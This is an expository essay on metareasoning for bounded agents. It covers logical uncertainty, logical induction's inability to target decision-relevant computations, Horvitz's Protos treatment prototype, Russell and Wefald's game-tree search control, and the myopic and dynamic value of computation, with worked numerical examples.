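# Choosing What to Compute as a Decision Problem for Bounded Agents

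## Thinking as a costly action

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. An agent with limited time, such as a person, a chess program or a robot, cannot work out everything relevant to a choice before it has to choose. It must decide which questions to think about, what method to use, and when to stop and act. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied this problem since the middle of the twentieth century, and many of them have treated thinking as one more action that uses resources and has an uncertain result. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay reduces the practical problem to which computations will best inform a decision and how long an agent should think before acting.

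A chess program choosing a move could examine far more lines of play than it has time for. Choosing a move on the board is a decision at the *object level*, the level of actions in the world. Choosing which line to examine next, or choosing to stop examining and move, is a decision at the *metalevel*. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) makes this distinction. A *computation* here is any unit of reasoning that uses time or another limited resource and has a result the agent cannot fully predict, such as working out one more chess position. The program cannot simply run all of them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian) points out that a program that calculates its way to the right chess move may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

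The classical theory of rational choice has no metalevel. It assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*, that measures how good the outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent may be ignorant of a great deal, since the probabilities are its own, but the theory assumes that working out what they imply takes no time or resources.

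Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, raised this problem in a 1967 paper that Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, takes as a starting point. Savage imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking but suspected that any attempt to build one would end in paradox. Icard separates the problem of how to describe a person who knows what pi is but doesn't know the digit from the problem of how to compare ways of deliberating when each has a cost.

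### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the first problem with the example of a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on an input that somebody set by tossing a coin out of sight, no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell, and somebody has to look. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, the available information already determines the answer, and only the computation remains to be done.

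Ignorance of the coin is *empirical uncertainty*, while ignorance of the digit is *logical uncertainty*. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, and thinking alone can reduce it. It can remain even when an agent has no empirical uncertainty about its universe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme case in which an agent is sure of an exact mathematical description of its universe but unsure of most of what the description implies. Logical uncertainty also does not require randomness. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) points out that whether a statement has a proof is not random, yet people find some unproved statements plausible and others not, and a theorem can surprise only someone who thought it unlikely.

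Ordinary probability theory does not allow such attitudes, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7", because every statement implies every mathematical truth. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who gives the 7 a probability of one in ten violates this requirement, though that seems the only sensible probability to give before doing the calculation.

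If an agent may hold such in-between probabilities, a computation resembles an observation. The agent has some expectation of the result before running it, and running it takes time or money. Afterwards the agent's probabilities have changed, and perhaps its preferred action has too. Icard describes an experiment as a question put to nature and a computation as a question put to oneself. A driver choosing between two highways can ask himself or herself how heavy the traffic usually is at this hour, or try to recall whether there was construction on one of them. The answers are in the driver's memory in some form, but they don't affect the choice until the driver recalls them.

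### The value of information

This likeness matters because a theory of when to make observations already existed. According to Hay and colleagues, Ronald Howard set out information value theory in 1966, and James Matheson applied it to computations in 1968. I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in the same way. Good later used "type II rationality" to mean maximizing expected utility while accounting for the costs of deliberation.

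The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected utility of choosing now. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* also mentions another definition, the most that a person should pay for the answer, which can differ from the first when the person's attitude to risk matters. Icard illustrates the value of information with a traveller who has an appointment and finds two trains at the platform, only one of which is right. A timetable hangs upstairs, but both trains will leave before the traveller can read it, and the next one would make the traveller late for the appointment.

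If arriving on time has a utility of 10, arriving late 7, and missing the appointment 0, a traveller with no idea which train is right has an expected utility of 5 from guessing. Knowing the right train at once would raise this to 10, so the information is worth 5. Going upstairs to get it makes the traveller late, which lowers the utility by only 3, so the traveller should go. A traveller who is already 80% sure has an expected utility of 8 from guessing. The information is then worth only 2, less than the 3 lost by going upstairs, so this traveller should board without checking.

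Free information generally doesn't lower an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always do what it would have done without it. The exceptions include games, mentioned by Icard, in which a player is worse off because the others know what it has learned. Otherwise, any argument for thinking less has to rest on the cost of thinking.

An agent may expect a computation to change its estimate, but it cannot expect the change to go in a particular direction on average. If it did, it should have moved its estimate already. For example, an agent that gives a binary digit an even chance of being 1 expects that computing the digit will move this probability to either 0 or 1. It considers the two outcomes equally likely, so their average is the one half it started from.

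The same arithmetic applies to choosing a method. In an example Icard adapts from the philosopher Ian Hacking, a scientist must tell the local authorities whether the risk of ice on the roads is high enough to justify using harsh chemicals. The scientist can attempt an exact calculation, which takes hours and may be infeasible, or run a simulation, which gives a rougher answer. The scientist can also first spend an hour finding out whether the exact calculation is feasible. With the payoffs and costs in Icard's model, the best plan is to spend that hour and then choose a method. If the cost of computing were much higher, the scientist should report ice without computing anything.

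Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, call such cases problems about how to decide rather than what to decide. They describe a research programme in psychology that assumes people solve these problems by weighing the quality of a decision against the resources needed to reach it.

### What counts as a good belief

Beliefs can also come up for judgment without any decision in view, and there are three common tests.

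An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match frequencies. About 30% of the claims to which it gives 30% should turn out true. If 80% of them do, its probabilities are not much use. Calibration is fairly easy to achieve. An agent that gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each of a thousand remote decimal digits of pi will be close to calibrated while knowing nothing about any of them. An agent that has computed all thousand digits will be calibrated too.

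The *log score* distinguishes these agents. It is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what turned out to be true. In base 2, certainty in the truth scores 0, a probability of one half scores −1, and a probability of one tenth scores about −3.3, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. An agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

The third test is *exploitation* by bets. An agent that gives a statement 70% will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. If it gives 70% to "this program outputs 0" and 60% to "this program outputs 1", a bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.30. At most one can pay out, so the agent loses at least 30 cents whatever the program does. Bettors call such a sure loss a Dutch book. The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues adapts this idea to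 reasoners who have not yet worked everything out. It rules out only unlimited gains by bettors who can compute their bets efficiently and who risk a limited amount.

### A digit of pi, with a price on computing

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. Option A pays 1 if the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of pi is 1 and 0 otherwise. Option B pays 0.6 for sure. Probably no computer can compute that digit. The only advice from the classical theory is to compute it, but Oesterheld and colleagues think the sensible choice is B if nobody can predict the digit better than chance.

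Suppose instead that the digit is close enough for the agent to compute it for a fee. The agent then faces a metalevel decision about whether to compute the digit before choosing between A and B. It gives the digit an even chance of being 1. If it acts at once, A is worth 0.5 on average and B is worth 0.6, so it takes B. If it computes first, it has an even chance of finding a 1 and taking A, for a payoff of 1, or finding a 0 and taking B, for 0.6. The average payoff is then 0.8, which is 0.2 more than acting at once, so the agent should compute the digit for any fee below 0.2.

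All of the 0.2 comes from cases where the computation changes the choice. When the digit is 0, the agent chooses B, as it would have without thinking. When the digit is 1, which happens half the time, it switches and gains 0.4.

Now vary what B pays and leave everything else alone.

| Payoff of B | Acting at once | Computing first, before the fee | Worth of computing | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
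| 0.2 | 0.5 (take A) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (either) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (take B) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (take B) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1 (take B) | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The last column is the *information gain*, the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty measured as entropy. An even chance between two possibilities is one bit of uncertainty, and computing the digit removes all of it. The expected log score also rises by one bit, from −1 to 0. Neither figure depends on what B pays, but with a fee of 0.1, the agent should compute the digit when B pays 0.6 and not when B pays 0.9. When B pays 1, no value of the digit would make A the better choice, so the agent should not pay any fee to compute it.

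For a general probability *p* that the digit is 1, and a payoff *b* for option B, computing is worth the smaller of *p*(1 − *b*) and (1 − *p*)*b*. This is the agent's average loss from acting on its current best guess. Multiplying both payoffs by a thousand makes computing worth a thousand times as much, even if the probability stays at one half.

When an answer comes in steps, the value of the full answer also limits how much thinking is sensible. Hay and colleagues prove that, if every computation costs the same, the average number an optimal agent runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. At 0.01 a step, that allows an average of 20 steps when B pays 0.6 and 5 when B pays 0.9. If the digit takes a thousand steps, and the early ones give no hint of the result, the agent should not start. The limit applies only to the average. In some problems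 the evidence can keep cancelling out, so an optimal agent may, with small probability, spend more on computation than the decision is worth.

So an agent's belief alone does not determine whether it should think. An agent that cannot predict the digit can do no better than a probability of one half by any of the three tests of belief, and it assigns one half in every row of the table. Garrabrant and colleagues list among their algorithm's drawbacks that it does not make decisions and does not "think about what to think about".

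The value of computing still depends on the agent's beliefs, so bad beliefs can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose A is worth 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, B is worth 0.6 either way, and computing the digit carries a fee of 0.1. An agent that for no good reason gives the digit a 90% chance of being 1 expects to gain only 0.06 from computing, which is less than the fee, so it takes A without computing. It should have assigned an even chance, at which A is worth 0.5 and computing first is worth 0.7 after the fee.

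## The view that beliefs can be judged on their own

An agent with bad probabilities can misjudge whether a computation is worth the resources it uses, so a natural approach is to get the probabilities right first. On this view, the quality of a belief does not depend on what the agent wants. Goals matter only when the agent uses its beliefs to make a choice. Logical induction is probably the most developed standard of this kind for agents that have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know.

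### Shares in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that works like the dollar tickets in a Dutch book, and the reasoner posts a new price for each share every day. Only the prices it has posted count as its beliefs.

Proofs come from the *deductive process*, a computable list of sentences that is finite on any day and only grows. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The process represents a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. A good reasoner should give high probabilities to many theorems long before their proofs arrive.

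A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy for each day, which determines how many shares to buy or sell given that day's prices and all earlier ones. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*². A trader doesn't need any estimate of which sentences are true. For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

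Strategies must respond smoothly to prices, because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One such sentence means "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A share in it is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price. If the trader's orders change smoothly, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

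On any day, many sentences are still unsettled, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the holdings in every open "world", meaning every assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all open worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

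Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. After that it gains 50 cents a day forever, so the market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose "P or Q" has a proof but neither P nor Q does. Ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten of Q at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and once "P or Q" is on the list, they are worth at least $10 in every open world.

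### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable logical inductor for every deductive process by constructing one. Their algorithm starts from a list of all efficient traders, which it makes by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. Each day it runs the program up to its limit and uses the output if it is a valid strategy. A program that runs out of time makes no trade that day.

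On day *n* the algorithm takes the first *n* traders on the list. It makes copies of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget. It then adds the copies' trades together, giving trader *k*'s copy with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. The first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, and the tenth trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/2048. The result is one large trader, called the trading firm, which can never lose more than $2 in total. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and so would the firm.

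The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and so cannot profit in any world. The algorithm tries sets of fractional prices until it finds one close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

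### The case for leaving goals out

A standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on goals yields beliefs that can serve any later purpose. An agent often doesn't know which decisions it will face, and agents with quite different goals could use the same inductor.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, also provides a precedent. It describes a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The predictor has no goals, and no computer can run it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that its basic pattern (consult many experts, reward the accurate ones, penalize complexity) is still common in statistics and machine learning. They offer logical induction as the counterpart for reasoning about logic and do not intend it for practical use. So it would be unfair to reject the standard merely because the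 algorithm is slow.

The main argument for the criterion is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected a list of properties that earlier writers thought good reasoning about logic should have. They designed their algorithm around only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient bettors, and then proved that ten more follow.

One of these is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader who never held more than one share could buy at each low, sell at each high and gain at least 20 cents per cycle forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and the limiting price of every theorem is 1.

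An inductor can also assign high probability to true statements before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Running the program proves each single case. In the long run, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 to "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by day *n*, even if the run takes vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

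The calibration result is slightly weaker than one might expect. Among the sentences in an efficiently generated sequence to which the inductor gives about 80%, the proportion of true ones settles at about 80% if it settles at all. The condition is needed because truths can come in clusters. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of pi decides whether the sentences in each block are all true or all false. A probability of one half is right for each sentence, but the reasoner will look badly calibrated most of the time.

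Self-trust bears most directly on metareasoning, because an agent that expected further thought to make its beliefs less accurate would have no reason to keep thinking. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to sentences about its own future probabilities. In the long run, its current probability for a sentence matches the probability it expects to assign later. Given that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is roughly 95% or more.

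The approach is still in use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies it to programs that can read each other's source code and must decide whether to cooperate. Such a program might look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but a search with a limited budget either finds one or finds nothing. Prices would give the program a degree of confidence during the search. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bets by computationally limited bettors as both a definition of understanding in language models and a training objective. It cites earlier work by Andrews and Sarkar, who computed sure-loss bets against language models only as a measurement.

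### Where the choice of computation is missing

A program in Levine's game must eventually make its move. Each day, a logical inductor gives a probability that the other program will cooperate, but it doesn't give a reason to move now or wait another day, or identify which proofs to look for in the meantime.

The deductive process is external to the inductor, and the existence theorem holds for any such process, so the inductor has to take proofs in whatever order they arrive. In the standard example, a theorem whose shortest proof has 10,000 characters appears on day 10,000, even if it is needed sooner.

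The algorithm's own work also follows a fixed order. On day *n* it simulates the first *n* traders on the list, and pending decisions can't move a trader further up. It gives a price of 0 to any sentence those traders don't trade, so an agent that urgently needs a probability for a sentence may find a 0 there only because no trader so far has traded it. A designer could put more useful traders first, since any computable list that includes every efficient trader will do. But the designer has to choose the order before the algorithm starts, and probably before anyone knows what the decisions will be.

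An inductor that ignores an important question loses only a limited amount of money on it, so the bets don't ensure that it answers the question in time for a decision. Suppose an agent must choose on day 100 between an option that pays 1 if a sentence X is true and an option that pays 0.6 for sure. X is provable, and a few days of targeted work would have turned up the proof. But the inductor keeps X at 50 cents until the proof arrives on day 150, and prices it at $1 from then on. Because X is still at 50 cents on day 100, the agent takes the 0.6 when it could have had 1.

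A trader that buys one share of X on each of the first 149 days gains $74.50 from this neglect, and one that buys a million shares a day gains $74.5 million. Both stop gaining on day 150, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. So the inductor still meets the logical induction criterion, however much the decision on day 100 mattered to the agent.

Garrabrant and colleagues generalize this point in a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Roughly, this is because a few days of bad prices can change any trader's fortune only by a bounded amount. In the paper's example, a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to 0 on the 23rd day. An agent whose only decision fell on that day would still act as if "1 + 1 = 2" were certainly false.

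The criterion therefore does not constrain what an agent believes at any particular deadline, or at any finite set of deadlines. Such a set would include the deadlines for all the decisions a person or machine makes over a lifetime.

There is also no general way to find out how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable rule can take a provable sentence and a margin of error and return a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. If there were such a rule, one could use it to determine whether any given sentence is provable. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that was still too low after the day given by the rule, and one of the two searches would always succeed. But mathematicians have long known that no program can settle provability for every sentence of arithmetic.

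Neglect becomes exploitable when it keeps recurring. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of questions, one due each day, and an efficient program can generate a provable sentence for each. If the inductor underpriced infinitely many of these sentences by some fixed margin on the day they were due, a trader could gain without limit. So for any given margin, the inductor must price all but finitely many of them within that margin of their correct value by the day they are due. Logical induction therefore constrains timing, but it doesn't limit how many early questions the inductor may get wrong.

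The constraint also applies whether or not anyone needs the answers. A program can compute the *n*th binary digit of pi in time polynomial in *n*, so an efficient trader can bet on it. A logical inductor must therefore learn to assign accurate probabilities to these digits, the *n*th by day *n*, even if no decision ever depends on one. For digits that no efficient trader can predict, the inductor meets the criterion by keeping its probabilities at one half until the digits are proved. This holds even when one of these digits decides a large prize and the agent has ample resources to compute it.

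### Two inductors over the same theory

The order of proofs can make one logical inductor much more useful than another without making it a better inductor. Suppose two logical inductors for Peano arithmetic have deductive processes that eventually list the same theorems. The first process begins with the lemmas that settle a true sentence X, and the second begins with those that settle a true sentence Y. On day 100, the first inductor assigns probability 1 to X and 1/2 to Y, while the second assigns 1/2 to X and 1 to Y. Inductors with these probabilities must exist, because one can choose any probabilities for the first hundred days.

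| What the agent can bet on at day 100 | Payoff with the first inductor | Payoff with the second inductor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if X is true, or 0.6 for sure | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 if Y is true, or 0.6 for sure | 0.6 | 1 |

Both inductors satisfy the criterion and end up certain of X and Y. Their log scores on the two sentences are equal on day 100, and if both started by assigning probability 1/2 to each sentence, each has gained one bit of information. The agent still has good reason to prefer one inductor because of which sentence the agent's payoff depends on.

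A defender might answer that the order of the lemmas shouldn't matter much, because logical inductors outpace their deductive processes. That may often be true in practice, but the theorems about outpacing concern infinite sequences of sentences in the long run and don't guarantee anything about X on day 100.

### Desideratum 15 and the suggested remedy

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has the first twelve properties on their list of desirable ones but lacks the fifteenth, decision rationality. A method with this property should be "able to target specific, decision-relevant claims" and reason about them as efficiently as its resources allow. They trace this requirement to Savage. An agent that met it would refine its probabilities only until the right decision became clear. They report that someone who wanted an inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture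 (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would have "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations".

One can defend the omission as a division of labour. Ordinary probability theory doesn't tell a scientist which experiment to run either. The scientist has to supply utilities and costs and calculate the value of information, and nobody counts this against probability theory. But the comparison is imperfect, because the classical scientist is assumed to have unlimited computation for that calculation. Here computation is the scarce resource, and the inductor has already used a great deal of it, in an order that nobody chose with the decision in mind.

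Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to that defence, though they describe it as purely speculative. A separate algorithm with limited resources would decide what to compute. It would use a partly trained logical inductor to determine which other mathematical facts are probably relevant to its question, and how. Occasionally, it would determine that the best use of its resources was to train the inductor further.

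Part of the remedy looks promising. Since a logical inductor has prices for its own future prices, the allocating algorithm could use them to estimate the value of more thinking. In the earlier choice between 1 if X is true and 0.6 for sure, suppose that X now stands at 0.5, and that the inductor gives a 25% chance that X will stand at 0.8 tomorrow and a 75% chance that it will stand at 0.4. These average to today's 0.5, as self-trust requires. An agent that acts today takes the 0.6. An agent that waits has a 25% chance of an option worth 0.8 and otherwise takes the 0.6, for an average of 0.65. Another day of thinking is worth the difference, 0.05, before subtracting the value of the computing time used. Self-trust also allows the agent to treat a future price of 0.8 as a payoff of 0.8.

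These numbers are only as accurate as the inductor's forecasts when the algorithm requests them, and those forecasts, like everything else the inductor produces, have only long-run guarantees. An inductor can satisfy the criterion and still be very wrong today about tomorrow's prices. Consulting it also takes a lot of computation, because the published algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and finds its prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that someone might try a narrow domain, a set of very simple traders and standard approximation methods, though they regard the performance of such a system as an empirical question. These changes could make the inductor practical to consult, but the proofs would no longer apply.

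The allocating algorithm might also choose which proofs to look for, so that its choices became the deductive process. The construction seems to allow this, since each day's prices depend only on proofs that have arrived by that day. The inductor would keep its guarantees about all of arithmetic as long as every theorem was eventually proved. Spending one day in a thousand on the general list would be enough. The logical induction criterion is therefore compatible with a sensible allocation of effort, which counts in its favour.

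A foolish allocator that worked on Y whenever the payoff depended on X, and on X whenever it depended on Y, would also produce a logical inductor, as long as it spent its one day in a thousand on the general list. To prefer the sensible allocator to the foolish one, the agent needs a standard that accounts for its decisions and the resources each computation uses.

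## The view that each computation should be valued by the decision it may change

The sensible allocator is better than the foolish one because its work can change the agent's choice. Several decision analysts and computer scientists have generalized this idea. They value a computation by how much it is expected to improve the agent's eventual decision, and they hold that the agent should run it only if that improvement outweighs the time and other resources the computation uses.

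### Putting a price on analysis

Matheson's 1968 paper applied this standard to the work of decision analysts. An analyst with a bidding problem can do a complete analysis, a numerical approximation or a set of random simulations. Matheson valued each procedure by combining the payoffs of the bidding problem with a model of the procedure. The paper also valued clairvoyance, in which someone reveals the uncertain quantities to the analyst, and no analysis can be worth more than that.

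Good's type II rationality is the ideal form of the same standard. As Hay and colleagues explain it, a type II rational agent solves its metalevel decision problem optimally before it acts. The ideal doesn't specify how to do this, and finding the best sequence of computations can take longer than solving the original problem. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this undermines the ideal.

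Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) divides the value of running a program into the expected utility of the best action available given the results so far and the utility lost through the reasoning itself. This loss comes mainly from delay, but it can also come from, for example, a physician's inability to follow the program's explanation. The net value of further computation is the increase in expected utility minus the additional loss.

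Horvitz was interested in medical programs that use belief networks, diagrams of the probabilistic links between diseases, symptoms and test results. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the size of the network. When time is short, a rough method can therefore have a higher expected utility than the exact one.

### Protos

Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes Protos, a prototype that decided when to stop calculating a probability and recommend a treatment. In one test problem, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The physician has narrowed the cause to either hypovolemia, a shortage of blood volume, or left-ventricular failure, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. The two treatments conflict. Hypovolemia calls for extra fluid and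 heart failure calls for drugs that remove fluid, and the wrong choice can threaten the patient's life. Horvitz gave the four possible outcomes these utilities:

| | Patient has hypovolemia | Patient has heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for hypovolemia | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Treat for heart failure | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, treating for heart failure is better only if the probability of heart failure is above 80%. The correct treatment also loses value with delay, and in Horvitz's first model it does so ten times as fast for heart failure as for hypovolemia. The threshold therefore rises above 80% while the program calculates.

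Protos divides the calculation into subproblems. This network has 108 of them, and each takes about eight seconds to solve. At the start, the probability of heart failure could be anything from 0 to 1. Each solved subproblem narrows the range, and Protos begins with those that narrow it most. After each one, it estimates how much the next would improve the treatment decision and subtracts the loss that the extra delay would cause. If the result is positive, it continues. Otherwise it recommends the treatment that is best at the midpoint of the remaining range. The time it spends on these estimates also counts as delay.

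In the first case, Protos stopped after 9 seconds and one subproblem and recommended treating for hypovolemia. The whole range already lay below the threshold, so no further calculation could have changed the recommendation. Solving all 108 subproblems would have taken 865 seconds and led to the same treatment. Horvitz values the early recommendation at 0.72 and the late one at 0.66.

The second case was closer. The patient had a history of heart failure, and Protos stopped after 89 seconds and 11 subproblems, with the threshold still inside the range. It again recommended treating for hypovolemia. If an exact analysis took no time, the best choice would have been to treat for heart failure, with a value of 0.23. Protos's recommendation was worth 0.21, still more than the full analysis, which was worth only 0.18 because of its long delay.

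A simpler rule would also have beaten the full analysis in these cases. It stops as soon as the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, and it never estimates the value of the next subproblem. In the first case, it stops when Protos does. In the second, it does 0.01 worse than Protos. It does 0.04 worse in a case about breathing difficulties, which uses another network. So most of the gain in the two heart cases came from stopping once the answer was settled.

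Horvitz chose the cases to illustrate the method and made delay more harmful than it would be in most medical situations. The values also depend on treating the network's exact probabilities as correct. They show that Protos handled the trade-off in Horvitz's model well, but not that patients would have fared better.

### Search steps as decisions

A game-playing program has the same problem, but with thousands of tiny computations instead of 108 large ones. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treat each step of a search as a decision, just like a move on the board. They value each step by the utility it adds to the program's eventual move.

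Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of *α*, and the program could examine some other move. If the new estimate for that move is *x*, the program gains *x* − *α* when *x* is above *α* and gains nothing otherwise. The expected benefit of the step is then

∫<sub>*α*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *p*(*x*)(*x* − *α*) d*x*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the new estimate. For example, let the best move stand at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. If a step will move the lower estimate to either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, the program gains 0.1 half the time, so the step is worth 0.05. If it can only move the estimate to 0.45 or 0.55, the step is worth nothing. A step that examines the best move itself is worth something only if that move's estimate could fall below the second best.

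The program repeatedly takes the step whose benefit most exceeds the loss from the time it takes. When no step's benefit exceeds that loss, the program makes the move that looks best at that point. To value a step, Russell and Wefald assume that the program will move right after it. They acknowledge that this assumption is "untenable in general", since two steps together can change a decision that neither could change alone.

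Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*, develops the general theory. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes one of its main simplifications, which is to treat the utility of acting after some thought as the utility of the action itself minus a penalty that depends only on the time taken. This suits a game better than Protos's patient, for whom the harm from a minute's delay depends on the disease and the treatment.

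Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, tested a refined version at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores to a fixed depth and skips lines it can prove irrelevant. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Against alpha-beta at depth 2, each program won 8 games, and Russell's examined 9,280 positions while alpha-beta examined 44,866. At depth 6, Russell's program won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323, about 60 times as many. Eight games are too few to show that Russell's program played better, but such a large difference in positions examined is unlikely to be luck. Russell doesn't report running times, which would include the time spent deciding where to look.

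### The metalevel decision problem

Russell and Wefald's program estimates the value of one step at a time. Hay and colleagues describe the whole sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions with uncertain results.

Here the state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can either stop or run one of the available computations, which adds a result to the list and subtracts *c* from its total reward. Its reward for stopping is the expected utility of the best object-level action, given the results on the list. The value of a rule for choosing computations is therefore the expected utility of the final choice minus *c* times the expected number of computations.

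Let *m*(*s*) be the expected utility of the best action in state *s*, and let *s*′ be the state after the agent runs a computation, which is uncertain beforehand. The *myopic value* of the computation is

E[*m*(*s*′)] − *m*(*s*).

The first term is what the agent expects to get if it runs the computation and then acts at once, averaged over the possible results. The second is what it gets by acting now. Subtracting *c* gives the net myopic value.

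Now let *V*(*s*) be the expected payoff from state *s* if the agent makes every later choice optimally, with the cost of later computations already subtracted. The *dynamic value* of the computation is

E[*V*(*s*′)] − *m*(*s*).

The only change is that *V* replaces *m* in the first term, because the agent may continue computing after it sees the result. *V*(*s*) is either the payoff from stopping, *m*(*s*), or the highest value of E[*V*(*s*′)] − *c* among the available computations, whichever is larger.

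An agent can always stop, so *V* is never smaller than *m*, and the dynamic value is never smaller than the myopic value. Hay and colleagues conclude that an optimal agent will compute whenever a myopic agent would. But a myopic agent may stop when an optimal one would continue.

### One known option and one unknown

Suppose an agent must choose between a known option worth 0.5 and an unknown option worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. At first, the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can run simulated trials of the unknown option, which succeed at its true rate. After *a* successes and *b* failures, the expected success rate is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2).

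With no trials, both options are worth 0.5. A first trial is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the unknown option is worth 2/3 and the agent takes it. If it fails, the unknown option is worth 1/3 and the agent takes the known 0.5. The average is 7/12, so the trial has a myopic value of 1/12, or about 0.083. The agent loses only 0.01 by running the trial, so it's well worth running.

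Suppose the first trial succeeds. If a second trial also succeeds, the unknown option's estimated value rises to 3/4. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/2, which is still as good as the known option. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so the second trial has a myopic value of 0. By symmetry, the same holds after a first failure, so a myopic agent always stops after one trial.

The second trial does have a dynamic value, because a failure would make a third trial useful. After one success and one failure, another trial is worth 1/20, or 0.04 after subtracting its cost. The chance of a failure after a success is 1/3, so the second trial has a dynamic value of about 0.013, slightly more than its cost.

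Working backwards through the possible results gives the whole optimal policy at this cost. The agent runs two trials and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it runs two more and stops if those agree. If those disagree too, it runs a fifth trial and acts on the majority.

| Policy | Average number of trials | Payoff before cost | Payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
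| Myopic | 1 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| Optimal | 2.8 | 0.605 | 0.577 |
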